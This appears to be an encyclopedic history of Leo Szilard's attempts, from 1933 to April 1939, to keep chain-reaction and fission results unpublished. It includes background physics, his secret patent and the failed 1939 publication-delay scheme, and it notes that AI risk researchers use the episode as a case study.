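# Leo Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret, and its use as a case study in AI risk

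## Chain reactions and Szilard's first plans for secrecy, 1933–1938

Leo Szilard (1898–1964) was a Hungarian-born physicist who worked on nuclear chain reactions, the process behind both reactors and atomic bombs. In 1939 he tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. The attempt failed within months, when a team in Paris chose to publish, but by the summer of 1940 physicists in the United States had a nearly complete system of self-censorship. AI researchers study the episode because the scientists involved tried to hold back dangerous knowledge before any government told them to. According to *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, looked into the episode to check whether Szilard had, as people claimed, foreseen a disruptive technology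 and successfully reduced its risk.

### The physics of a chain reaction

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The number of protons determines the element. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and physicists call these variants isotopes. A nucleus repels an approaching proton but not a neutron, so even a slow neutron can enter it.

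Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium, after it absorbs a neutron. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy, compared with a few electronvolts from burning a molecule of fuel. It also releases an average of about 2.5 neutrons, called secondary neutrons, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), the standard history of the secrecy campaign. If the neutrons from each fission cause, on average, at least one more fission, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction.

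Not every secondary neutron does useful work. Some escape through the surface of the material, and some disappear into nuclei that swallow them without splitting. Call the wasted share L. The number of new fissions that each fission causes is then

k = 2.5 × (1 − L)

The reaction grows if k is above 1, which means that L must stay below 60%. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, ten rounds of fission (ten "generations") give these results:

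| Share of neutrons lost | k | Neutrons after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.75 | about 56 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.25 | about 9,300 |
| 20% | 2.00 | about 1,024,000 |

How fast this happens depends on how long each generation lasts. With half the neutrons lost, a single neutron takes roughly 250 generations to multiply into enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of fissionable uranium. In pure metal, a generation lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process would take a few millionths of a second, though in practice the heat blows the metal apart first. Where the neutrons have to slow down before they cause fission, a generation takes closer to a thousandth of a second.

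The break-even point also depends on the number of secondary neutrons per fission. With 2, the reaction can sustain itself if it loses no more than 50% of its neutrons, and with 3.5 the limit is 71%. Physicists in 1939 did not know how many neutrons each fission released, so they could not tell whether a chain reaction was possible. A larger ball of uranium also loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because doubling its radius multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. Below a critical size, no chain reaction can grow.

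Natural uranium is a poor material for a chain reaction. More than 99% of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Fission by slow neutrons comes from the rare isotope uranium-235, about 0.7% of the total. The absorption cross-section measures, in units of area, how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron. Uranium-235 has a far larger cross-section for slow neutrons than for fast ones, but the secondary neutrons released by fission start out fast. The remedy, which Szilard (1943) set out in a wartime patent draft, is to mix the uranium with a moderator, a light element that slows the neutrons through collisions. The moderator must not absorb many neutrons itself. A hydrogen nucleus, as in ordinary water, is roughly a hundred times as likely to absorb a slow neutron as a carbon nucleus in graphite. Heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen,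 also absorbs very few.

A reactor of this kind can make the material for a bomb. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes plutonium, element 94, after two radioactive decays. Plutonium splits about as readily as uranium-235, and chemists can separate it from uranium because it is a different element. Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 takes enormous industrial effort because the two are chemically almost identical. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. None of this was known when Szilard began in 1933.

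### How physicists published in the 1930s

A physicist with a new result usually sent a short letter to a journal, mainly *Nature* in Britain or the *Physical Review* in the United States. The date the journal received the letter normally determined priority, the credit for finding something first.

In early 1934, researchers in three countries converged on one idea within about six weeks, because the first of them had published their results. On 10 February *Nature* carried a letter by Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie in Paris, who had made ordinary elements radioactive by bombarding them with alpha particles (helium nuclei) and who suggested that neutrons might do the same. Szilard, then a refugee in London without a post, filed his first patent application on the subject on 12 March. On 25 March Enrico Fermi in Rome reported that neutrons did make elements radioactive.

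Szilard owed his own start in the field to this system. In the summer of 1934 he borrowed radium at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London and, with T. A. Chalmers of the hospital's physics department, showed that gamma rays knock neutrons out of beryllium. They also found a chemical way to concentrate the radioactive atoms that neutrons produce. *Nature* published both results in September. McLennan, Grimmett and Read were already discussing the beryllium experiment at an international conference in London that autumn (*Discussion*, 1935), and within six months Oxford had offered Szilard a fellowship. Szilard joked in *Reminiscences* (1968) that the work made him a nuclear physicist in the eyes of Oxford but not of Cambridge.

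According to Weart, careful scientists held results back until they were ready, so that nobody would spread a garbled version or use a hint to reach the next result first. These delays lasted weeks or months and served the eventual publication. But even the scientists who felt most responsible for the uses of their work abhorred the idea of keeping results secret for the sake of the outside world. They believed that without open criticism, science would go wrong as well as slow down.

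Before 1939, scientists usually responded to a frightening possibility in physics by discussing it publicly, in lectures and in print. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of talk about atomic energy from before that year, much of it alarming. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that perhaps lacked only a detonator. Pierre Curie used his Nobel lecture in 1905 to warn of radium in criminal hands, though he still expected more good than harm from new knowledge. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a public meeting in 1916 that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy of the atom until people had learned to live in peace.

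### The idea of 1933

By 1933 Rutherford had grown impatient with such speculation. The year before, at his Cambridge laboratory, James Chadwick had identified the neutron, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons from a high-voltage machine. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, gives the energy of the protons as 700 kilovolts. Each split released much more energy than that, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped for power from such reactions was talking moonshine.

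Szilard read a report of the speech in a newspaper. In tape recordings made more than twenty-five years later, he said he was crossing Southampton Row in London when he saw a way round the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons after absorbing one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Rutherford had objected that accelerating projectiles takes energy and nearly all of them miss. A chain reaction would avoid this problem because it would produce its own projectiles, and neutrons have no charge for the nucleus to repel. Historians dispute the exact date of the insight but accept that Szilard had it.

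Szilard was quick to think of bombs because he had read about them. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel written in 1913, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. He regarded it as fiction at the time, but took it more seriously once he had a mechanism in mind.

Szilard had not yet found an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He planned to test all ninety-two elements, one after another, but could not find anyone to pay for it. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he might get the money for such a fantastic idea in Russia but never in England. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the £2,000 Szilard asked for but failed.

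### What the patent said

Szilard filed patent applications for the idea from March 1934 onwards, and they led to two British patents with the same title. Number 440,023, which the Patent Office published in December 1935, covered making radioactive elements with neutrons. Number 630,726 dealt with the chain reaction. He applied for it at the end of June 1934, added to the application in early July and completed it in April 1935.

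The physics of size in it is impressive. Szilard's draft specification, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, considers a hollow sphere of reacting material and asks how the density of neutrons, s, varies with the distance r from the centre. The equation is

D · d²(rs)/dr² + A · (rs) = 0

Here D = aw/3 measures how readily neutrons spread, where a is the average distance between collisions and w is the neutrons' speed. A = w/(af) measures how fast they multiply, where f is the average number of collisions needed to produce one new neutron. The critical thickness of the layer is therefore proportional to √(D/A), which equals a√(f/3). If every third collision yields a new neutron, that length is a. If only one collision in 300 does, it is 10a. Near the critical thickness, the layer multiplies the neutrons from a weak source at its centre a thousandfold or more. Beyond it, according to the draft,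 one can produce an explosion. Szilard also saw that a jacket of water or lead would lower the critical thickness by scattering escaping neutrons back. All of this also applies to fission.

The nuclear reactions in the draft do not carry over to fission. The draft describes three kinds of chain. The first uses only ordinary neutrons and needs a "metastable" element, one heavy enough to release energy when it breaks apart. Szilard's examples were uranium and thorium. In the second, neutrons alternate with gamma rays. In the third, which Szilard came to rely on, neutrons alternate with "double neutrons", two neutrons bound into a single particle. A carbon nucleus would absorb a double neutron and emit a single one, and a beryllium nucleus would then absorb the single neutron and emit a double one. Physicists had no evidence that usable particles of this kind existed. Even if they had existed,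 each step would have produced only one particle for the next, so the number of reactions would not have grown.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, reviewed the published patent on his blog, Restricted Data, in 2014 and called its details a confused mess. He calculated that one round of the carbon and beryllium chain would release about 3.3 million electronvolts, a small fraction of the energy released by one fission. Szilard's alternative, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two, would multiply the neutrons but consume energy. In the complete specification of April 1935, Szilard also called it essential that two kinds of neutron take part. Wellerstein's view is that the patent does not describe a bomb and barely describes a reactor.

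### Visionary or crank

Wellerstein concluded that a physicist in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed Szilard as something of a crank. Szilard's scheme for a chain reaction lacked its essential component, fission, and he had put wrong guesses in its place. The good parts of the scheme became easy to pick out only after fission was discovered.

Gene Dannen, a long-time researcher on Szilard, objected at length in the comments. He argued that double neutrons were respectable speculation, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. He added that the beryllium reaction should have released energy according to the atomic masses published at the time, but the mass given for helium was wrong. Dannen considered the vague language that Wellerstein took for confusion to be competent patent drafting, which always claims as much as it can. He also pointed out that Szilard's colleagues had never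 read the applications, and that they doubted him because they wrongly thought atomic energy was impossible in principle.

Wellerstein seems to have the stronger argument about the mention of uranium. Szilard listed it because it emits alpha particles, which is no sign that a nucleus will split, and he expected a nucleus to release a neutron or two, not break in half. Dannen has a point about the bomb, since Szilard did write about exceeding the critical thickness and producing an explosion. But he was describing what would follow if a suitable element existed. Nobody had found one, and his colleagues had no particular reason to believe there was one. Szilard's position and his colleagues' were both sensible on the evidence of 1934, which makes it hard to learn from the case how to recognise a good early warning.

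Szilard's admirers and Wellerstein agree that the work did help in one way. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years when the news of fission came, so he knew at once which question to ask.

### Why keep the patent secret?

Szilard wanted to keep his chain-reaction patent secret, which British law at the time allowed only if the inventor assigned it to the government. He approached the War Office first. On 27 September 1935 he went to the Research Department at Woolwich and explained his ideas to its Director of Radiological Research. Coombes (1935) replied on 8 October on behalf of the Director of Artillery, confirming an earlier decision that the War Department had no reason to keep the specification secret.

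The Admiralty accepted the patent a few months later, in February 1936 according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website on the history of the bomb. Szilard assigned it without payment, and it stayed secret until September 1949. By then the British atomic energy authorities had reviewed it again and reached much the same conclusion as the War Office. Perrin (1949), an official at the Ministry of Supply, wrote to Szilard that the application relied on isotopes for which there was still no evidence, that it would be legally invalid, and that the government had no interest in it.

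Sources disagree about what Szilard hoped to achieve. He wrote in 1957 that he had wanted secrecy because a working chain reaction could set off violent explosions, and in his reminiscences he said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. Weart largely accepts this explanation, since a patent was the only way a scientist could then restrict the use of his work. The Nuclear Weapon Archive also describes his aim as protecting the idea from harmful use.

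Wellerstein disagrees. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told Grace in 2014 that Szilard was trying to bring the idea to the attention of the British authorities and never imagined that a patent would stop the Germans. A request for secrecy sent the application through military channels, where technical and security staff would have to examine it, and Szilard hoped that they would then fund research.

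Some evidence suggests that Szilard wanted the government's interest. He visited Woolwich to make his case, he was looking for money in those years, and he warned the government of explosives thousands of times as powerful as ordinary bombs, which was likely to attract attention. But his letters from May 1936 suggest that he wanted scientists to control the patents, and they are better evidence than recollections from 1957 or 1960. He told Cockcroft and Rutherford that he did not regard the patents as his property but saw himself as a sort of self-appointed trustee, and he suggested that men such as Chadwick, Cockcroft, Joliot and Fermi should decide what to do with them. If double neutrons existed, scientists might use the patents to gain some influence over a dangerous development; otherwise, the patents mattered little. Meanwhile, he had taken care to keep any patent that mentioned double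 neutrons out of print.

So Szilard did want the patent to conceal his idea, as well as to get official attention and give scientists a say. But it could do little to conceal the idea, because all it kept secret was one document in an Admiralty file. Anyone else who read Rutherford's speech and the Joliot-Curies' letter could have had the same idea, and only an agreement among the people likely to have it could have kept it secret.

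### The proposal of 1935

Szilard had begun to argue for such an agreement in 1935. He told one professor that his ideas might bring about an industrial revolution but could cause a disaster first, and that the scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. He also wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, with a specific plan, which Weart found in his papers. Physicists would agree to share experimental results in the dangerous zone only with people working on nuclear physics in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

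The plan would only have kept results from a wider audience. Members could continue their research and read and criticise each other's results. But the plan did not protect priority, so a physicist who kept to it could lose the credit to an outsider who published. When Szilard revived the scheme in his telegrams of 1939, he added a way of recording who had been first. The original plan also had no means of enforcement beyond its members' good faith.

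Ten years later, Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell and Churchill's scientific adviser, gave a different account of the conversations in a letter to the head of the American bomb project, which appears in *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945*. He recalled that Szilard had wanted scientists to agree not to help put chain reactions to any lethal use. Szilard may have proposed both this refusal to do weapons work and the scheme in the 1935 letter, which concerns who gets to see results.

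Szilard's plan for secrecy came to nothing, as he had expected. He wrote that action would look premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". Weart gives several reasons for the cool reception. The leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he was after money because he took out patents, and they found the idea of secrecy in science entirely alien. Any one of these reasons would have been enough. Since hardly anyone besides Szilard believed in the danger in 1935, we cannot tell from their refusal whether physicists would have rejected secrecy about a danger they did believe in.

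Szilard applied the rule to himself. In January 1936 he observed what he took to be signs of a neutron with four times the usual mass. When Cockcroft invited him to speak on his slow-neutron work at the Kapitza Club, a discussion group of Cambridge physicists, Szilard replied that he could not yet talk about such things in public, but wanted to discuss the observations privately with Cockcroft and a few others. He wrote on 21 May that one implication was rather frightening and that it might be better not to publish anything on so dangerous a subject, though he granted that he was probably exaggerating. No such particle exists, so the first result that Szilard withheld for fear of a chain reaction was a mistake. Open criticism is meant to catch such mistakes, as physicists who disliked secrecy had pointed out.

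Szilard moved to the United States at the beginning of 1938 and gave up his Oxford post after the Munich crisis that autumn, convinced that war was coming. His last candidate for a chain reaction was indium, a metal that showed more radioactive forms under neutron bombardment than it should have. Two weeks of experiments at Rochester, New York, explained the extra forms without any splitting by neutrons. He had not tested uranium. Dannen argues that this was because he trusted Fermi and the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who all believed that neutrons turned uranium into heavier elements. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the secret patent, because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann's report that uranium had broken into much lighter elements appeared on 6 January 1939, and on 26 January Szilard cabled London to cancel his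 letter.

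## The attempt to stop publication, January to April 1939

Szilard heard about fission in early January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton. He saw at once that the two fragments of a split uranium nucleus would have more neutrons than nuclei of their size normally do, and would probably emit some. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a set of drafts and transcripts for a memoir, he recalled being obsessed with the thoughts that somebody had to find out quickly whether fission releases neutrons, and that the few laboratories in America, Britain and France able to do the experiment had to agree to keep a positive result from the Germans.

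Szilard thought that Joliot and Fermi were the physicists most likely to have the same idea. Fermi was now nearby, as a professor at Columbia University in New York. He had fled Italy because the Fascist racial laws affected his Jewish wife, and had arrived in the United States about three weeks before the news of fission. But Szilard caught a cold in Princeton and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. Meanwhile Fermi also thought of secondary neutrons, and talked about them at a private meeting of physicists in Washington.

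### Fermi and Szilard disagree

When Szilard recovered, he asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that all this ought to stay secret. A few days later Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant. Fermi said that secondary neutrons, and therefore a chain reaction, were only a remote possibility. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it is the chance of dying, and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds.

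The dialogue comes from tapes that Szilard recorded about twenty years later, so the exact words may be wrong, but the disagreement fits what both men did over the next three months. Szilard explained that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Each approach was sensible for a different job. A physicist who announces effects that have a 10% chance of being real will usually be wrong, but someone guarding against a German atomic bomb can accept nine false alarms for one real one.

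Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard as saying that the two men rarely disagreed about science and always disagreed about "principles of action" as war approached. They also seem to have disagreed about how likely a bomb was. Fermi had made a rough calculation of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would leave in Manhattan, but according to Weart he soon concluded that fission would probably release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. Byers adds that when the physicist Mark Oliphant visited in the spring of 1941, Fermi was still interested in building a reactor, not bombs. Fermi sincerely believed in open science, but that belief was easier for him to hold than it would have been for someone who expected a bomb within a few years.

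### Two letters to Joliot

In late January a Columbia secretary opened a telegram by mistake. Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot in Paris, had sent it to tell George Placzek, a physicist who had just been there, that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard heard about it and concluded that Joliot was looking for secondary neutrons. He had misread the telegram, because Joliot began work on fission only after Placzek had left Paris. Szilard recognised that Halban probably meant the ordinary secrecy of a scientist who is not ready to publish. But by then Joliot was working on fission, and Szilard decided to write to him.

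On 2 February Szilard sent Joliot a very cautious letter. He said he was writing only to help Joliot understand a cable he might have to send in a few weeks. He wrote that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction would be possible, which might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in America had begun to discuss keeping such results out of the journals and asking colleagues in England and France to do the same, but had reached no conclusion. Fermi was doing the experiments and might be the first to get reliable results. Szilard said he would be glad to hear of any results from Paris, and that if Joliot came to think physicists should not publish certain things, the Americans would take his opinion very seriously.

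In the letter, Szilard only warned Joliot and promised to send word. He did not ask Joliot to hold anything back, but he later remembered the letter as firmer than it was. In a covering note for a copy of it, he described it as suggesting that Joliot "collaborate with us in keeping any positive results secret", and on tape he recalled telling Joliot that there should be no publication if neutrons appeared.

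Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was trying to understand what happens when uranium splits, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was. He also asked for help for another Italian refugee scientist, but did not mention secrecy. From the two letters, Joliot could gather that the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia was competing with him and that Szilard, who had no post there, was worried. Weart concludes that the French had every reason to expect Fermi to publish first if they waited.

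Neither Joliot nor his collaborators, Halban and Lew Kowarski, replied. Weeks passed without a cable from Szilard, and Kowarski recalled that they assumed the idea had been abandoned, so they published.

### The neutron experiments

Szilard had no job and no radium, so he borrowed $2,000 from the inventor Benjamin Liebowitz, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Columbia let him work there as a guest for three months. His partner was Walter Zinn, who had already built a suitable detector.

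An experimenter has to bombard uranium with many neutrons to cause fission, and the few that fission releases are hard to pick out among them. Szilard told them apart by their speed. He used gamma rays from radium to knock slow neutrons out of beryllium, a method he and Chalmers had found in 1934. The slow neutrons were enough to split uranium, and any fast neutrons in the detector had to come from fission. On 3 March he and Zinn detected them after one afternoon's work. Szilard later wrote that he had little doubt that night that the world was "headed for grief", according to *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

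Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, were running a different experiment in the same building. It did not work well at first because their source itself gave off fast neutrons. When they borrowed Szilard's source, they saw the effect too. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

Wigner thought the matter too serious for physicists to handle alone and pressed his colleagues to tell the government. Fermi went to Washington and cautiously described the possibilities to a Navy committee. According to Smyth, the Navy did no more than express interest and ask the physicists to keep it informed. This left the physicists to decide about secrecy themselves.

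On 15 March, as the Columbia groups finished writing up their work, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. The next day the physicists sent two papers to the *Physical Review*, one by Szilard and Zinn and one by Fermi's group. As Szilard remembered it, they asked the journal to delay printing briefly. A few days later Szilard and Fermi met in Washington with Edward Teller, a Hungarian physicist like Szilard. Szilard and Teller wanted to keep the results secret. Fermi disliked the idea intensely because he saw publication as basic to the morality of science. After a long argument, he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He agreed to have George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, ask the journal for an indefinite delay.

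Before they left Washington, they learned that Joliot, Halban and Kowarski had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The note must have appeared on 18 March, not 16 March as Weart says, because *Nature* came out every Saturday, 18 March was a Saturday, and the French team's next note on the subject appeared five weeks later, on 22 April. An American news agency put out a story about the March note on the 16th, perhaps from an advance copy, which may explain the earlier date.

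### Szilard's case for staying silent

Fermi now saw no secret left to protect and wanted to publish everything. Szilard replied that the French had taken only a first step. They had shown that fission releases some neutrons, but they had not published the crucial figure, the average number per fission. If Columbia kept quiet, he argued, "Joliot would have to come around", because the Americans could read his results while he could not see theirs.

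This argument is attractive because it relied on Joliot's self-interest, so nobody had to trust him. Its weakness is that he did not need the American results very much. He had a powerful radioactive source and two able colleagues, and less than three weeks later he had his own estimate of the number. That estimate was too high, so he could have learned something from Columbia, but he had no way of knowing this. Silence would also have let the French take credit, with each paper, for something that physicists at Columbia had already measured. This would probably have hurt Anderson and Zinn, who were at the start of their careers, more than Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize.

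Nobody found out whether the argument was right. It did not convince Fermi, but he reluctantly agreed to let Pegram decide. Pegram hesitated, and others at Columbia told him that trying to restrict publication was futile and an undesirable breach of scientific custom.

### The scheme of 31 March

Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who was also a close friend of Halban's, drafted a long telegram without waiting for Pegram. Weisskopf signed it and sent it to Halban on 31 March, asking him to inform Joliot. In it, they explained that American physicists had submitted papers on the same subject before the French note appeared and were still holding them back for the reasons in Szilard's February letter. They asked whether Joliot would do the same.

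Under the arrangement the telegram proposed, a physicist with a new result would send a paper to a journal as usual. The journal would register the paper to establish the author's priority, but would delay printing it until it was certain that there were no harmful consequences to fear. Meanwhile, the author would send copies to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Weisskopf added that the group was seeking the help of *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*.

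This proposal added protection for scientific priority to Szilard's 1935 plan. It gave Joliot a better reason to cooperate than American silence alone, because he would receive the Columbia results if he joined.

Weisskopf and Szilard did not say who would decide when a result had become safe, or what would happen if a member published anyway. The protection of priority was also weaker than it looked. A date in an editor's files could settle a dispute later, but it would not help a physicist who needed a job or a grant in the meantime and could not show anyone the paper.

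Weisskopf sent a similar cable on the same day to Blackett, by then at Manchester. He called the chance of grave misuse in Europe "remote but not negligible". Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac, the Cambridge theorist, asking him to support Blackett. He warned that although American physicists were very willing to cooperate, their interests might suffer if they followed the procedure alone.

### Who agreed

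The British answered quickly. Blackett cabled on 3 April that he was waiting for a letter with the details, and both he and Cockcroft promised their support. The organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate too.

In the United States, the most urgent case was Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, where Richard Roberts had already seen neutrons coming from uranium. The group promised to withhold further papers. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined the effort. He was especially useful because nearly every important physics paper in the country passed through his office, so he could put anyone who took up the subject in touch with the organisers. Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois also promised to keep quiet. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, probably heard about the plan when he visited New York on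 3 April.

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose institute in Copenhagen made Denmark the scheme's fourth country, was visiting Princeton. Szilard, Teller, Weisskopf and Wigner debated the scheme with him. Bohr very much doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. He thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to keep really important results from military experts, and the subject was already public. Teller remembered him insisting that physicists must never bring secrecy into physics. Bohr still agreed to go along, and drafted a letter asking his colleagues in Copenhagen to publish nothing on the subject until they had cabled him their results and received an answer, though he apparently did not post it straight away.

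Most of these people agreed easily because they had little to give up. According to Weart, only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were then doing experiments of this kind. Roberts had already published his result, and the British had nothing comparable to withhold. Outside Columbia, Szilard was asking only the French to make a real sacrifice.

### The French refusal

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski cabled back around 5 April. They called the proposal very reasonable but said it came too late. They had received Szilard's letter but never the cable he had promised. They had also learned the week before that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work.

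The news from Science Service was misleading. Roberts had found delayed neutrons, which the radioactive fragments give off in the seconds after fission. They make up fewer than one in a hundred of the neutrons from uranium-235, or about 0.016 per fission, far too few to sustain a chain reaction by themselves. A bomb depends on the neutrons released at the moment of fission, which nobody had reported seeing until March.

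Robert Potter, who wrote the February release, kept in touch with the Columbia physicists and shared their excitement. He put the possibility of an explosive chain reaction in his headline. He noted that Roberts's neutrons might not be enough for one, but he also quoted Fermi as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. On 16 March, Science Service wrongly described the French discovery as "comparable with, and a confirmation of" the announcement from the Carnegie Institution. Weart thinks it very likely that the French had seen this release. If they had, it must have seemed to them that the Americans had already revealed the secret and taken the credit.

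Szilard tried to correct the mistake by cabling that Roberts's papers dealt with delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and that Tuve's group had recently promised to cooperate. He said the Americans had delayed their own papers so far, and asked whether the French would delay theirs or thought that everybody should now publish everything. He was almost inviting Joliot to decide for both sides. Joliot answered that he had studied the matter and was in favor of publishing now.

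Joliot gave his reasons in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he had found the request for a delay very awkward, because he was certainly one of the first to understand Szilard's reasons. But others were working on the question besides his team and the people Szilard had managed to warn. Scientific journals and newspapers, in France and abroad, had also explained clearly what the discovery might mean for energy. Joliot said he had no other reasons. He supported an agreement in principle, but thought it could work only if it included every laboratory capable of the research.

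It is unclear whether Joliot's condition covered laboratories in Germany. They were capable of the research, but the purpose of the scheme was to exclude them, so if he meant to include them, no version of the plan could have satisfied him. If he meant only laboratories outside the dictatorships, the organisers were much closer to satisfying him than he knew, because Szilard had not told him how many people had agreed.

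Weart gives further reasons, based on team members' later recollections. Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues found it hard to believe that everyone would keep such an unprecedented pact, and they risked losing the credit to anyone who broke it. As far as they knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics community were promoting the idea by themselves, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. They also thought that industrial power from reactors was much closer than weapons, and they might have trouble raising funds to develop it if others published first. Finally, they doubted that secrecy would work even if everybody joined. Copies passed around four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely understood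 the importance of chain reactions already.

Joliot's letter dates from the time, but he was writing to a competitor and had good reason to leave out credit and funding. The later recollections are more convincing on those points because they are less flattering. In his official history, Smyth gives a simpler explanation, that Joliot apparently refused because of one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined. That letter, presumably Roberts's, may have prompted the first French cable, but it can hardly have been the main reason, because Joliot refused again after Szilard had explained that Roberts's neutrons were harmless.

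According to both Joliot's letter and later recollections, the French expected the results to come out whatever they did. If someone else is going to publish anyway, a team that holds back loses the credit and protects nobody, a problem that AI risk researchers have since modelled formally. The expectation was largely mistaken, because the French team's only rivals were at Columbia and had put their own papers on hold. The French, like Fermi, had imagined laboratories everywhere racing to find secondary neutrons.

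Timing made things worse. Szilard had promised in February to cable when the Americans reached a decision. But they did not agree to delay publication until about the day the French note appeared, and Weisskopf's telegram went out almost two weeks after that. By then, the French had heard nothing from Szilard for eight weeks.

### Columbia publishes

The French refusal convinced Pegram, at Columbia, that any attempt to impose secrecy was hopeless. He did not know how much support Szilard and his friends had won elsewhere. Szilard cabled Joliot that Columbia had just decided to publish the papers it had sent to the *Physical Review*.

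Szilard gave another reason for the decision, which he said Pegram had told him. Rabi had visited Illinois and found that Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments. He concluded that the results had already leaked and that keeping them secret was pointless. But Goldhaber was part of the scheme. Szilard had told him about the experiments under a promise of secrecy, and Goldhaber had talked to Rabi only because Rabi belonged to the Columbia group. A list of members would have prevented the mistake, but the organisers had been recruiting people one at a time, by letter and word of mouth.

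Szilard was also poorly placed to hold out. Rabi had warned him that no one else at Columbia wanted to withhold the papers, and that this would make his position difficult and eventually impossible. Szilard was still a guest there, and on 6 April Pegram wrote to confirm that he could use the laboratory until 1 June.

The journal held the papers back only briefly. Szilard's correspondence with Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, and Mitchell, the publications manager at the American Institute of Physics, includes a notice of 28 March that moved his paper from the 1 April issue to the 15 April issue. It appeared on 15 April, together with the paper from Fermi's group. In *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, Szilard and Zinn (1939) explained that the fragments of a split nucleus have a large excess of neutrons and are probably in an excited state,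 so one might expect them to emit neutrons at once, perhaps more than one per fission.

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, and the journal printed it on 22 April. The true average is about 2.5, so the French figure made a chain reaction look easier than it is. The Columbia figure was too low. In a *Memorandum* (1939) written the day after the French estimate appeared, Szilard considered it almost certain that the number was about two. Weart reports that the French note nevertheless convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility, and that it helped to start government-backed research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

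### How close did the plan come?

Weart judged that the effort failed disastrously "after coming within an inch of success". There is a good case that it came that close. Within about a week, the organisers had won over almost everyone they approached. The experiments were difficult, and few laboratories had both the equipment and a reason to try them. The *Physical Review* was ready to hold the papers, and if Joliot had said yes, Pegram would probably have agreed too.

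The plan came close to winning physicists' agreement, but their agreement would not have guaranteed secrecy. By the time Weisskopf sent his telegram, the press had been discussing explosive chain reactions for five weeks, and anyone could read in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Joliot could still have helped to hide only how many neutrons it releases and whatever physicists discovered next. Physicists at any good laboratory who had read the March note knew what to measure. German physicists would probably have found a rough figure themselves, perhaps within months.

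A few months of secrecy might have been useful, since the war began in September and physicists in France and Britain then stopped publishing on fission anyway. It is doubtful that the agreement would have lasted that long. Fermi had accepted a delay only because two friends outvoted him, and he changed his mind as soon as the French note appeared. Bohr did not believe in the arrangement when he joined it. The physicists would have had to keep to the agreement through a summer of new results, with nobody in charge of deciding what was dangerous.

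Bohr and Fermi had a strong point when they objected that the subject was already public. But the failure in April does not support Bohr's broader claim that physicists could hardly keep anything truly important from military experts. The organisers gave up when one team refused to join, before there was a secret for the Germans to uncover.

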